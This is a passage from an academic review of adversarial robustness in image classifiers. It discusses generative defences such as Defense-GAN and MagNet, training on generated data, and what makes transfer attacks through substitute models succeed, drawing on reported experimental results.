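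Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, argue that a generator that receives a picture or its gradient may produce only one narrow kind of perturbation around that picture, especially if it is trained only to raise the classification loss. Their generator receives only random numbers. It learns to produce perturbations that maximise the distance between the classifier's internal features for clean and perturbed pictures, measured by how far one set of features would have to shift to match the other. The classifier learns to label the clean pictures correctly while keeping that distance small. Baytaş and Deb report robustness comparable to that of gradient-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

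It is unclear how much the change of input contributes. Wang and Yu also trained classifiers against generators that received random numbers or only the label. Under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, these classifiers scored slightly better, at 35.2% and 37.7%, compared with 33.4% for one whose generator received the picture. Wang and Yu suspected that step sizes and the number of updates mattered more than the generator's design.

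### Searching for adversarial examples in latent space

In the second approach, the generator is an ordinary model of the data, and a search algorithm looks for inputs to it, called latent codes (z), that expose a weakness in the classifier. Jalal and colleagues built their Robust Manifold Defense on this idea. It starts from an attack on Invert-and-Classify, their example of a projection defence.

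Suppose that a real picture x lies within a distance η of its projection G(z). The attacker moves x by at most ε to x′, which lies within η of its own projection, G(z′). The two projections can then be at most η + ε + η apart. So if an attack within these limits succeeds, there must be two latent codes whose pictures are close together but classified differently. The "overpowered attack" searches for such a pair directly:

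maximise L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε,

where C is the classifier and L measures how much its two outputs differ. The attack is overpowered because the attacker chooses both pictures and also controls which codes the projection step returns. A real attacker has to start from a given picture and accept whatever code the search finds.

Jalal and colleagues then trained the classifier against this attack:

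min over θ of: μ · [largest L over pairs within 2η + 2ε] + (1 − μ) · [average loss on the training pictures],

where μ sets the balance between the two terms. The pairs need no labels, because the first term asks only that the classifier give both pictures a similar answer. The search is also easier than in ordinary adversarial training, because latent codes are short, and it can find weaknesses far from any training picture. But it depends on the generator. A poor generator leaves real pictures far from its range, which forces η up, and the classifier then has to give similar answers to pictures that may be quite different.

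The main demonstration used a gender classifier for CelebA faces. Before training, 93% of the pairs that the attack found met the distance requirement, and the classifier gave different answers for the two faces in 57% of those. After training, Jalal and colleagues ran the attack again for the same 10,000 iterations. All the new pairs met the requirement, but the classifier gave different answers for only 22% of them. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08, so even where the answers differed, the probabilities were usually close. Accuracy on clean faces remained 97% without the projection step.

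Many of the pairs combined features of both classes and differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair. A less confident classifier may be more sensible for such borderline faces, but it is harder to call either answer an error.

Jalal and colleagues also tested the original and retrained classifiers behind the projection step. On clean faces, the original classifier scored 84% and the retrained one 90%. Under PGD, the scores were 70% and 84% with a budget of 0.05, and 62% and 75% with a budget of 0.1. Under FGSM with the larger budget, however, the retrained classifier did slightly worse, at 77% against 80%. Jalal and colleagues say that such attacks cannot differentiate through the projection, so they presumably computed the perturbations on the classifier alone. If so, the classifier served as a substitute for the whole system, and these scores are weak evidence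 of how the system would perform against an attacker who can get past the projection.

They report 0% accuracy under the overpowered attack before retraining and 90% after. But they also report that none of the original pairs fooled the complete system, which they attribute to the imperfect projection. This makes the accuracies hard to interpret. They probably describe the classifier's response to the generated faces better than the security of the full defence.

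The MNIST experiment avoids this problem because it has no projection step. Jalal and colleagues began with a classifier that had already been adversarially trained with PGD. Its accuracy under attack had reached 100% on the training digits but stalled at about 90% on the test digits. They made one small update using 50 pairs from the overpowered attack, ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this cycle about ten times. They had to use the pairs sparingly because too many could make the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts and guess at random.

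Under white-box PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the new classifier scored 96.3%, compared with 89.9% for the original and 91.9% for TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training. The test used real test digits and no substitute model. At a budget of 2.5, the new classifier still scored 95.2%, while the original fell to 76.1% and TRADES to 69.6%. The new classifier's small drop could mean unusual robustness or gradient masking, and a transfer attack would have helped distinguish the two.

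Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, search a latent space made up of the classifier's own internal features. They train a generator to turn those features back into pictures, and they fit a linear boundary between two classes in feature space. They then push a picture's features across that boundary, decode the result, and train the classifier to give the decoded picture its original label. This assumes the decoded picture still shows the same thing, which becomes less certain the further they push the features. Zhou and colleagues say the retrained classifier also resists attacks built on classifiers of other designs, though these are only transfer attacks.

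### Extra training pictures, from GANs to diffusion models

The third approach uses PGD for the attack and the generator only to enlarge the training set. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) tried to close the gap between robustness on training pictures and on test pictures, which Jalal and colleagues also encountered. They measured how steeply the loss changes around a picture. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this steepness settled at a low level around the training pictures but kept growing around the test pictures, so the classifier had become hard to fool only near examples it had trained on.

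Rob-GAN trains a GAN whose discriminator doubles as the classifier, judging whether a picture is real and which class it belongs to. PGD perturbs the real pictures before they reach the discriminator. After this joint training, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the classifying part on real and generated pictures, both under attack:

minimise: [loss on attacked real pictures] + λ · [loss on attacked generated pictures].

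The finished classifier was tested with white-box PGD, which needs no substitute model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 29.6% with adversarial training alone to 36.4% with the GAN added. On 143 classes of ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, it rose from 8.3% to 13.7% at the largest perturbation budget reported, and clean accuracy rose from 20.1% to 32.4%. The GAN also converged three to seven times faster with an adversarially trained discriminator.

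By 2021, several groups had shown that adversarial training improved greatly with more real images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best known robust accuracy was 57.1% for classifiers trained on the standard 50,000 images and 65.9% for those trained with additional images from the web. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposed using generated images to fill in the data manifold between the real ones. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, then compared generators and worked out when generated images should help.

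Their method trains a generator and an ordinary classifier f on the original pictures, draws a large number of new pictures, and lets f label them. It then trains the robust classifier on a mixture:

min over θ of: α · E_real[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E_generated[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, f(x)) ],

where α is the weight on real pictures. It may seem odd that a generator trained on 50,000 pictures can add anything to them. Gowal and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs pictures spread across the whole data distribution, and that they can help without being realistic. In an extreme test, they fitted a simple bell-curve distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry pictures from it. With 80% real pictures in each batch, even these raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points.

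Pictures from better generators raised robust accuracy more. Their standard network reached 54.4% without extra pictures, 56.0% with a million from BigGAN, a large GAN, and 58.2% with a million from the newer StyleGAN2. The best result, 60.7%, came from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps and can therefore turn pure noise into a new picture.

The diffusion model's advantage seems to come more from variety than from visual quality, since StyleGAN2 scored slightly better on the usual quality measures. Gowal and colleagues looked for each generated picture's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training pictures, test pictures and other generated pictures. With an ideal generator, each group would contain a third of the nearest neighbours. For BigGAN, 70% were other BigGAN pictures, which suggests that its output was repetitive or far from the real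 data. For the diffusion model, 42% were other generated pictures, and the rest were split almost evenly between training and test pictures.

The labels from f did not have to be perfect. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their usual labelling classifier, which was 95.7% accurate, with one that was 74.5% accurate, their largest network still reached 59.8% robust accuracy. With the better labels and 100 million images from a diffusion model, the same network design reached 66.1%. At the time, that beat every entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, including those trained with extra real images.

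Gowal and colleagues provided stronger evidence than the earlier approaches did. They ran two demanding attacks directly on the finished classifier, so the robust accuracy did not depend on how closely a substitute model resembled the target. The attacks were MultiTargeted and AutoAttack, a set of different attacks that need no manual tuning, and the paper reported the worse result. Under attack, the best classifier still got about a third of the CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong, including those it already misclassified without an attack.

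The gains were also uneven across datasets. Adding a million diffusion-generated images raised robust accuracy from 56.8% to 60.9% on SVHN and from 21.6% to 26.7% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, generated images raised it only from 44.4% to 45.3%; that dataset already has many real images.

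## Why do attacks transfer, and what makes two models similar?

A transfer attack works when a perturbation that raises the substitute's loss also raises the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that, for small perturbations, the rise in the target's loss depends on how steep that loss is and on the angle between the two models' gradients. Researchers can use their formula to separate the protection a defence provides from the protection due to the attacker's poor choice of substitute.

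### How much a borrowed gradient raises the target's loss

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at a picture x, and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same picture. The attacker knows only ĝ and has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If the substitute's loss is nearly linear within that budget, the attacker's best move is to spend all of it in the direction of ĝ:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖.

If the target's loss is nearly linear too, it rises by the dot product δ · g, which multiplies the change to each pixel by the target's slope for that pixel and adds up the results. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

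rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between ĝ and g.

An attacker who has the target's own gradient gets cos θ = 1 and a rise of ε‖g‖, the most possible for a perturbation of this length. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps with a substitute. The size of the substitute's gradient doesn't matter, because the attacker rescales it to fit the budget.

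Suppose that the target's loss has to rise by an amount m before the label changes. The transfer attack then succeeds when

cos θ > m / (ε‖g‖).

So a larger budget can make up for poor alignment, which may partly explain why Papernot and colleagues' substitute did so much better at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 0.25. The formula also allows an attack to transfer from model A to model B but fail from B to A, because alignment is the same in both directions but ‖g‖ depends on the target.

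The derivation ignores the limits on pixel values and is only as accurate as the linear approximation. The value of cos θ at the clean picture describes only the first step of a multi-step attack, which computes gradients at many points along its path. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best step is FGSM on the substitute, and the rise is ε · sign(ĝ) · g, so the substitute's gradient must have the right signs at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

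### Two substitutes for the same defended classifier

The plane example from the discussion of projection shows how much the choice of substitute can matter. The classifier's score is x₁ + 2x₃, the generator's range is the plane x₃ = 0, and the clean picture (0.5, 0, 0) scores 0.5. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 and wants to push the score below zero. Everything here is linear, so the formula is exact if the loss is the negative of the score.

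The defended target sets x₃ to zero before classifying, so its score is x₁. The gradient of that score is (1, 0, 0), which has length 1.

Suppose first that the attacker has an exact copy of the classifier but leaves out the projection. The substitute's gradient is (1, 0, 2), and its alignment with the target is 1/√5, or 0.447. The target's score falls by 0.6 × 1 × 0.447 = 0.268, to 0.232, and the target still classifies the picture correctly.

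If the attacker adds the projection to the substitute, the two gradients are identical, so the alignment is 1. With the same budget and target as before, the score falls by the full 0.6, to −0.1, and the attack succeeds.

The two substitutes would be hard to tell apart by testing them on natural pictures, because all natural pictures lie in the plane, where x₃ is zero. The projection changes nothing there, so both substitutes give every natural picture the same score as the target. They differ only in how their scores change when someone pushes a picture off the plane.

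The example also shows how a transfer test can overstate a defence. A direct attack on the bare classifier lowers the score by 1.34. Adding the projection cuts this to 0.6 for an attacker who takes the projection into account and to 0.268 for one who doesn't, so each figure is smaller than the one before by a factor of √5. More generally, let r be the length of the part of a linear classifier's gradient that lies within a flat range, divided by the length of the whole gradient. Projection multiplies the effect of a fully informed attack by r, and the effect of an attack built on the undefended classifier by r². If r is 0.1, the informed attacker keeps a tenth of the original effect and the uninformed attacker keeps a hundredth, but the uninformed attacker can recover that factor of ten by building a substitute that includes the projection.

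Attacks transfer more easily in the other direction. An attack computed on the defended version lowers the bare classifier's score by 0.6 × 2.24 × 0.447 ≈ 0.6, which is enough to fool it.

These numbers depend on the ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the attacker could lower x₁ by the full 0.6 and also change x₃, so even the substitute without a projection would be good enough for the attack to work. That happens because this plane lines up exactly with two of the pixels, and a real generator's range wouldn't.

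### How well gradient alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the substitutes on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets. The models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Across pairs of substitute and target, alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack, as the formula predicts. Better-aligned models also produced more similar perturbations. The main findings also held for a detector of malicious Android apps, although the attacker could only add features to an app, and at most 30.

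Alignment is quick to compute because nobody has to run an attack. But it requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, so it's more useful to a defender, who owns the target and can check how close the substitute used in a test was. Even a low value can matter, because two random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. A substitute with an alignment of 0.2 has therefore learned a good deal about the target.

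Later experiments suggest that alignment at the clean picture leaves much of transfer unexplained. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) studied input diversity, a common trick in which the attacker randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient. On ImageNet, they built attacks on two ResNet-50 networks and ran them against four other networks. Input diversity raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the substitute had ordinary training, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the substitute had adversarial training.

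They also measured how often the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients agreed. Input diversity increased this agreement by 0.0053 for the ordinary substitute and reduced it by an average of 0.0004 for three adversarially trained ones. These changes are in the expected direction, but they are tiny compared with the changes in attack success, which exceeded ten percentage points. Only two of the nine pairs with an adversarially trained substitute individually showed a clear change in agreement.

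*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) reports a more direct counterexample from radar. It compares several attacks built on one ResNet-18 and transferred to three networks of other designs. The VMI-FGSM attack reached the best gradient alignment during the attack, but SSTA transferred better. The proposed explanation is that VMI-FGSM finds narrow spots where the substitute's and target's losses happen to match, and that its perturbations stop working a short distance away. That's plausible, though a single comparison can't establish it. Either way, following the target's gradient closely at certain points doesn't guarantee the best transfer.

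### Same architecture, same training data, same labels

Papers often describe a substitute by its architecture, which is easy to report but a poor guide to its gradients. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, two substitutes shared the target's architecture, but attacks crafted on the adversarially trained one lowered the target's accuracy far more than attacks crafted on the one trained on natural images.

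Architecture has some effect on transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested attacks within and between two families of model: convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, and vision transformers, which split it into patches and compare them. When both models had adversarial training, the targets' accuracy averaged 9.0% for attacks between convolutional networks, 12.0% for the single transformer-to-transformer pair, and 13.2% over all 32 pairs. These figures imply an average of about 22% for the ten pairs that crossed families, so targets were roughly 13 percentage points more accurate against those attacks than against attacks between convolutional networks.

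For an attack to transfer, training the substitute on the target's own pictures seems to matter less than training it on pictures of the same kind. Demontis and colleagues trained their targets and substitutes on separate pictures, and many of their attacks still transferred. Error rates were similar even when they cut the substitutes' training data to a fifth. Papernot and colleagues found similar evidence with a substitute trained on 100 hand-drawn digits, a set they expanded by querying the target.

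Papernot and colleagues' results suggest that label agreement, the share of test inputs to which two models give the same answer, is a weak guide to transfer. If they scored both models on the same test digits, the substitute that began with hand-drawn digits agreed with MetaMind's classifier on at most 72% of them, yet most of the adversarial examples made on the substitute transferred. In the plane example, by contrast, two models agree on every natural picture but have an alignment of only 0.447.

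If two models agree on every possible input, including perturbed ones, any attack on one works equally well on the other. Natural pictures are only a small part of those inputs, and the attacker is interested in the inputs around them. The defender could measure similarity better by comparing the models' answers on perturbed pictures, although that comes close to running the transfer attack itself.

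### Similar internal representations

Researchers can also compare the activations inside two networks, commonly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They feed the same pictures to both networks and choose a layer in each. For each layer, they make a table showing how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures. CKA scores the match between the two tables from 0 to 1. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to compare convolutional networks because it can also capture non-linear relationships.

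There is a mathematical reason to doubt that such scores predict transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider a network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the picture and w is a list of weights. Now build a second network that scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

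φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw.

The two changes cancel, because w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x). The networks give the same output for every picture, so any perturbation of the pixels has the same effect on both, however different their internal features are.

This changes if the attacker perturbs the representation instead of the picture. If Q is a random rotation, an attack on the first network's representation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The size of its effect on the second network averages about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, where H is the number of internal features. For 512 features, that is about 3.5%.

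Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers looked for single perturbations that would make a network mistake 20 pictures of one class for another class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that hadn't been used to build them. Perturbations of the internal layers succeeded on the source networks but rarely on the others. The ℓ∞ limits were loose, from 0.25 to 1.0, so the experiment is better evidence of the contrast between the two kinds of attack than of how transfer works under tight limits.

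Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared CKA scores with transfer more broadly, using 20 convolutional networks and 14 attack settings. They tried four measures of correlation and found no consistent relationship. SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for mobile devices, had the highest similarity score, 0.57, but attacks transferred between them less often than between most other pairs. A variant of the score that compared only layers at similar depths predicted transfer no better.

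A decision tree given the similarity score and the number of layers in each network predicted the success rates of some attacks well. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate, and for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks 91% were. For all targeted attacks together, only 8% were, and the tree did slightly worse overall than guessing the average. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, so the tree may have learned which networks were easy to fool without learning much about similarity.

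The data were also a poor test because all the CKA scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57 and most of the attacks transferred about 90% of the time or more, leaving little variation to explain. The direct attacks had a lower average success rate of 87%, which is odd, because an attack normally works best on the model it was built for. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools one particular network, and a change that small wouldn't usually fool 93% of others. The lack of correlation is to be expected from Gupta and colleagues' argument, but this experiment would probably have missed a moderate relationship.

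### Same defence and same degree of robustness

Whether the substitute and target share a defence seems to affect transfer more than how similar their architectures are. Awad and colleagues built attacks on four small networks and transferred them to eight larger ones, using both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. They tested 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The adversarially trained targets were 48.1% accurate against attacks from ordinary substitutes, but only 13.2% accurate against attacks from adversarially trained ones. Ordinary targets were 32.9% accurate against attacks from ordinary substitutes and 26.6% against attacks from adversarially trained ones.

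These accuracies include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, so they don't directly measure how often the attacks succeeded. The comparison between substitutes is still fair, because it uses the same targets and pictures. For defended targets, switching to a defended substitute changed accuracy by 35 percentage points, well over twice the change from switching between network families.

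The substitute model's degree of robustness has a less straightforward effect on transfer. Jiang and Chen attacked six ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the perturbation budget used in their adversarial training. They used an attack budget of 16/255 for each network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on Swin-B, a vision transformer with ordinary training.

| Budget in the substitute's adversarial training | Success rate against Swin-B |
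|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

A small amount of adversarial training more than doubled the substitute's success rate, but most of the gain was gone by 8/255. Matching the target's robustness therefore can't be all that matters, because the ordinary substitute would then have been best here.

This helps explain an apparent conflict between studies. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained substitutes were better even against ordinary targets. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found them better against defended targets but much worse against an ordinary ResNet-50. However, Djilani and colleagues used a perturbation budget of only 4/255 and a highly robust substitute, which the sweep suggests would have little advantage. Their ordinary substitute was also a wider relative of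 the ResNet-50 target, while Jiang and Chen's target had a very different architecture. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

A target can also resemble a substitute in only one of its parts. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second in their selection under direct attack, but several transfer attacks built on ordinary networks fooled it more easily than they fooled targets with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network was the weak point. A generative defence placed in front of an ordinary classifier may have the same weakness if its cleaning step lets part of the perturbation through.

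### Rival explanations of transfer

The formula predicts when an attack will transfer but doesn't explain why separately trained models should have aligned gradients. One older explanation is that models trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a version of this, in which perturbations line up with weights that the models share. Klause and Bunzel note that the evidence for it came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that later work didn't find the same alignment in ImageNet models. Gupta and colleagues' scrambled network is the extreme case, since it has the same boundary as the original and transfer is perfect. It is hard to explain why boundaries should still match away from the training images, where the data give no information about the correct label.

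Another explanation is that many different perturbations can fool the same model. Around a given picture, they fill a region with many dimensions, called an adversarial subspace, and the regions for two models can overlap. In the linear case, the region contains every direction whose cosine with g is greater than m / (ε‖g‖). In the plane example, the attacker can miss the ideal direction by up to 68 degrees and still fool the bare classifier, but by only 34 degrees with the projection in place. The gradients of the bare classifier and the defended target are 63 degrees apart, so an attack built on the bare classifier fails against the defended target, while an attack built on the defended version still fools the bare classifier. According to Djilani and colleagues, the experimental support for overlapping subspaces came from one-step attacks on MNIST networks with an ℓ2 budget of 4. Spread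 evenly over all the pixels, that budget would change each of them by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A third explanation is that attacks transfer better from substitutes with smoother losses. A very irregular loss has many small peaks that depend on chance details of training, and an attack that climbs one of them may fail because the target has no peak in the same place. Demontis and colleagues retrained each substitute on different samples of the same data and measured how much its loss at a given point varied. Simpler, more strongly regularised models had steadier losses and produced attacks that transferred better. Klause and Bunzel likewise found that small, simple networks such as AlexNet tended to be the best sources, although their unusually high success rates call for some caution.

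Jiang and Chen measured smoothness at a single picture. They added random noise of at most 1/255 to each pixel and calculated the average cosine between the gradients before and after. It was about 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for an adversarially trained one, so noise too faint to see turned the ordinary network's gradient by a large angle. This fits the jump in transfer after light adversarial training but doesn't explain the later decline, since there is no obvious reason why stronger adversarial training should make a network less smooth. Jiang and Chen cite earlier work suggesting that strong adversarial training also makes the substitute's gradients less like those of an ordinary target. Transfer would then peak where the substitute is smooth enough to give a stable direction and its gradients are still similar enough to the target's.

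The last main explanation is that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Some patterns, called non-robust features, help predict the label but are so faint that people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses them should fool both. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on these features, so the simplest version of this explanation predicts that an adversarially trained substitute should be worse at attacking ordinary networks. Jiang and Chen's substitutes were much better at it after light adversarial training, which counts against that version, though the decline at higher training budgets is consistent with it. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks come to share robust features instead, and that this gives them a common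 weakness.

How well a generative defence works depends on which of these explanations is right. If classifiers are vulnerable mainly in directions in which natural pictures never vary, like x₃ in the plane example, a good projection can remove most of the perturbation. But non-robust features are part of natural pictures, so a generator that reproduces its training data faithfully will reproduce them too. A perturbation that swaps one set of natural-looking features for another can then stay within the generator's range, and projection will leave it in place.

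## How much does the protection change with the substitute?

An ideal test would keep the defence, the attack and the perturbation budget fixed, and vary only how closely the substitute resembles the target. Research groups have tested different parts of that range, from ordinary classifiers to models that contain a working copy of the defence. But they also used different attacks and measured success differently, so the substitute doesn't account for all the differences between their results.

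### Defense-GAN against two ordinary substitutes

Samangouei and colleagues trained the substitutes for their black-box tests with Papernot and colleagues' method, starting from 150 test pictures. The attacker then ran FGSM on the substitute with a maximum perturbation of 0.3.

There were four target classifiers, A to D, and two substitutes. Substitute B had the same design as classifier B, with three convolutional layers. Substitute E was simpler, with two fully connected hidden layers. It had the design of classifier D without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

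The table gives the average accuracy over the four classifiers. The Defense-GAN column is for classifiers trained on the generator's reconstructions.

| Dataset and substitute | No defence | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, substitute B | 51.1% | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, substitute E | 48.9% | 60.4% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, substitute B | 40.8% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, substitute E | 28.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |

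The accuracy that Defense-GAN added hardly changed with the substitute. On MNIST it added 41 percentage points with substitute B and 42 with substitute E, and on Fashion-MNIST it added 14 and 15. Switching from B to E on Fashion-MNIST lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy by 11 points, but it also lowered the accuracy of the undefended classifiers by 12. Adversarial examples from E were more effective against most of these classifiers, with or without the defence.

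On MNIST, Defense-GAN recovered 87% of the accuracy lost to the attack when the attacker used substitute B, and 84% with substitute E. On Fashion-MNIST, it recovered 30% and 25%. The protection may therefore depend slightly on the substitute, but much less than it appears to from the raw accuracies.

MagNet's benefit changed more. On MNIST it added 16 points with substitute B but 12 with E, and on Fashion-MNIST the gain fell from 8 points to 4. Against MNIST examples from substitute E, classifier C scored 67.6% with MagNet and 80.5% with no defence. MagNet's scores here are far below those in Meng and Chen's paper, but the FGSM budget was at least 30 times theirs. Samangouei and colleagues also had less reason to tune MagNet carefully than their own defence.

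Neither substitute produced the stronger attack in every case. With another competing defence, adversarial training on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, classifier A scored 62.2% on MNIST when the attack came from substitute B and 93.3% when it came from E. This 31-point difference was the largest in the experiment, although E produced the stronger attack in most other cases. Testing only with substitute E would have made this classifier look nearly secure.

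The results also give little support for using architecture to measure how similar a substitute is to the classifier. If sharing a design made a substitute more dangerous, substitute B should have been unusually effective against classifier B, and substitute E against classifier D, which has nearly the same design as E. Switching from substitute B to E should then have reduced classifier D's accuracy the most and classifier B's the least. With Defense-GAN on MNIST, the opposite happened. Classifier B lost 2.2 points, the most of the four, and classifier D lost 1.1, the least. On Fashion-MNIST, D did lose the most, at 17.7 points, but B lost the second most, at 12.2.

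It is unclear what the two substitutes had learned to imitate. Samangouei and colleagues write that the target classifier supplied the labels, but don't specify whether Defense-GAN cleaned the queries first. If it did not, the attacker copied only the undefended part of the system, like the attacker in the plane example who left out the projection. If it did, the attacker had to learn the effect of the cleaning from labels alone, using an ordinary network with no cleaning step.

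Defense-GAN's benefit was stable when one ordinary substitute replaced another, but the experiment didn't test a substitute that also cleaned its inputs, so it can't show whether the benefit would hold in that case.

These transfer attacks still did more damage than the white-box FGSM attack. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN scored at most 58.6% across the eight pairings of classifier and substitute, but at least 62.9% under white-box FGSM. The white-box attack should have done at least as much damage, so the gap is a sign of gradient masking.

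### How the budget changes the result

Samangouei and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget while keeping the substitute fixed. They attacked classifier F (classifier B without dropout) with adversarial examples from substitute E. Defense-GAN ran 400 search steps from each of ten starting points.

| Budget ε | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
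| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

On MNIST, the attack had almost no effect until the budget reached 0.2. On Fashion-MNIST, it already lowered accuracy by 6 or 7 points at 0.1, and each further increase did more damage than the last. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.30 lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, slightly more than the drop from switching from substitute B to E. This roughly matches the transfer formula, in which a larger budget can make up for a poorly aligned substitute.

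A budget of 0.3 is very large for pictures of clothing. Samangouei and colleagues say that even a person struggles to recognise the class at that level, so some of the errors may not be failures of the defence. They also argue that a good attack should work at a low budget, because large changes are easier to detect. By that standard, the transfer attack was weak on both datasets. But FGSM takes only one step, so we can't tell from these results how well a multi-step attack on the same substitute would have done.

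### Attacking MagNet with copies of MagNet

An attacker who knows the design of a defence can train a similar one. Carlini and Wagner did this with MagNet, assuming that the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not those of the autoencoders that detect and repair suspicious pictures. Meng and Chen had claimed that MagNet was secure in this setting. The defender would use 16 autoencoders, and Carlini and Wagner trained 32 of their own.

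They then looked for one small change that would get past all their copies together:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max(sⱼ(x′), −κ) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

The first term keeps the change to the picture small. In the second, sⱼ(x′) is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the attacker's target label, after reformer j has cleaned the picture. This term stops falling once the target label leads by the margin κ, which Carlini and Wagner set to 1. The third term is positive whenever a detector's output Dⱼ exceeds its threshold τⱼ. A binary search finds suitable values for the constants c and d.

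Carlini and Wagner allowed for some mismatch between their copies and the original. They set their detectors to reject 1% of normal pictures, while MagNet's rejected only 0.1%, so a picture that barely passed their detectors would pass MagNet's more comfortably. The margin κ similarly allowed for differences between the classifiers. They ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent and made little effort to tune the attack.

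The attack succeeded for 99% of the MNIST digits and 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, even though each had to receive a specific wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than causing just any error. The average ℓ2 distance from the original was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for a direct attack on the classifier without MagNet. The changes needed were therefore 37% and 50% larger with MagNet, but still small. Spread evenly over the picture, they would shift each MNIST pixel by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each CIFAR-10 value by less than 0.01.

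Meng and Chen's attacks had rarely transferred between autoencoders, but they had built those attacks on a single autoencoder, and such an attack can exploit quirks that the others don't share. Carlini and Wagner's attack had to work on 32 autoencoders at once, so it was more likely to exploit a weakness common to all the autoencoders, including those the attacker had never seen. Choosing an autoencoder at random therefore offered little protection against this attack.

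Carlini and Wagner conclude that attacks transfer better from a local copy of the defence than from an undefended model. Their attack on MagNet succeeded almost every time when the substitute included copies of the defence. They give no success rate for attacks from an undefended model, but in Meng and Chen's tests, Carlini–Wagner attacks built on the classifier alone left MagNet at least 92% accurate on MNIST.

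This is the clearest evidence that a defence of this kind can depend on the attacker's ignorance. The comparison is across two papers with different attack settings and separately trained models, but the gap is so large that those differences are unlikely to explain it. However, Carlini and Wagner's attacker also had the exact classifier, so their experiment doesn't show how well the copies would have worked in front of a separately trained classifier.

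### Learning Defense-GAN from its outputs

The same approach is harder to apply to Defense-GAN, because the attacker would have to compute gradients through hundreds of search steps. *Stochastic Substitute Training* avoids this problem by training an ordinary network to reproduce the defended system's behaviour. The attacker adds different amounts of random noise to the pictures and records the target's raw scores for each noisy version. The substitute then learns to minimise

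the average of (target's raw score − substitute's raw score)²

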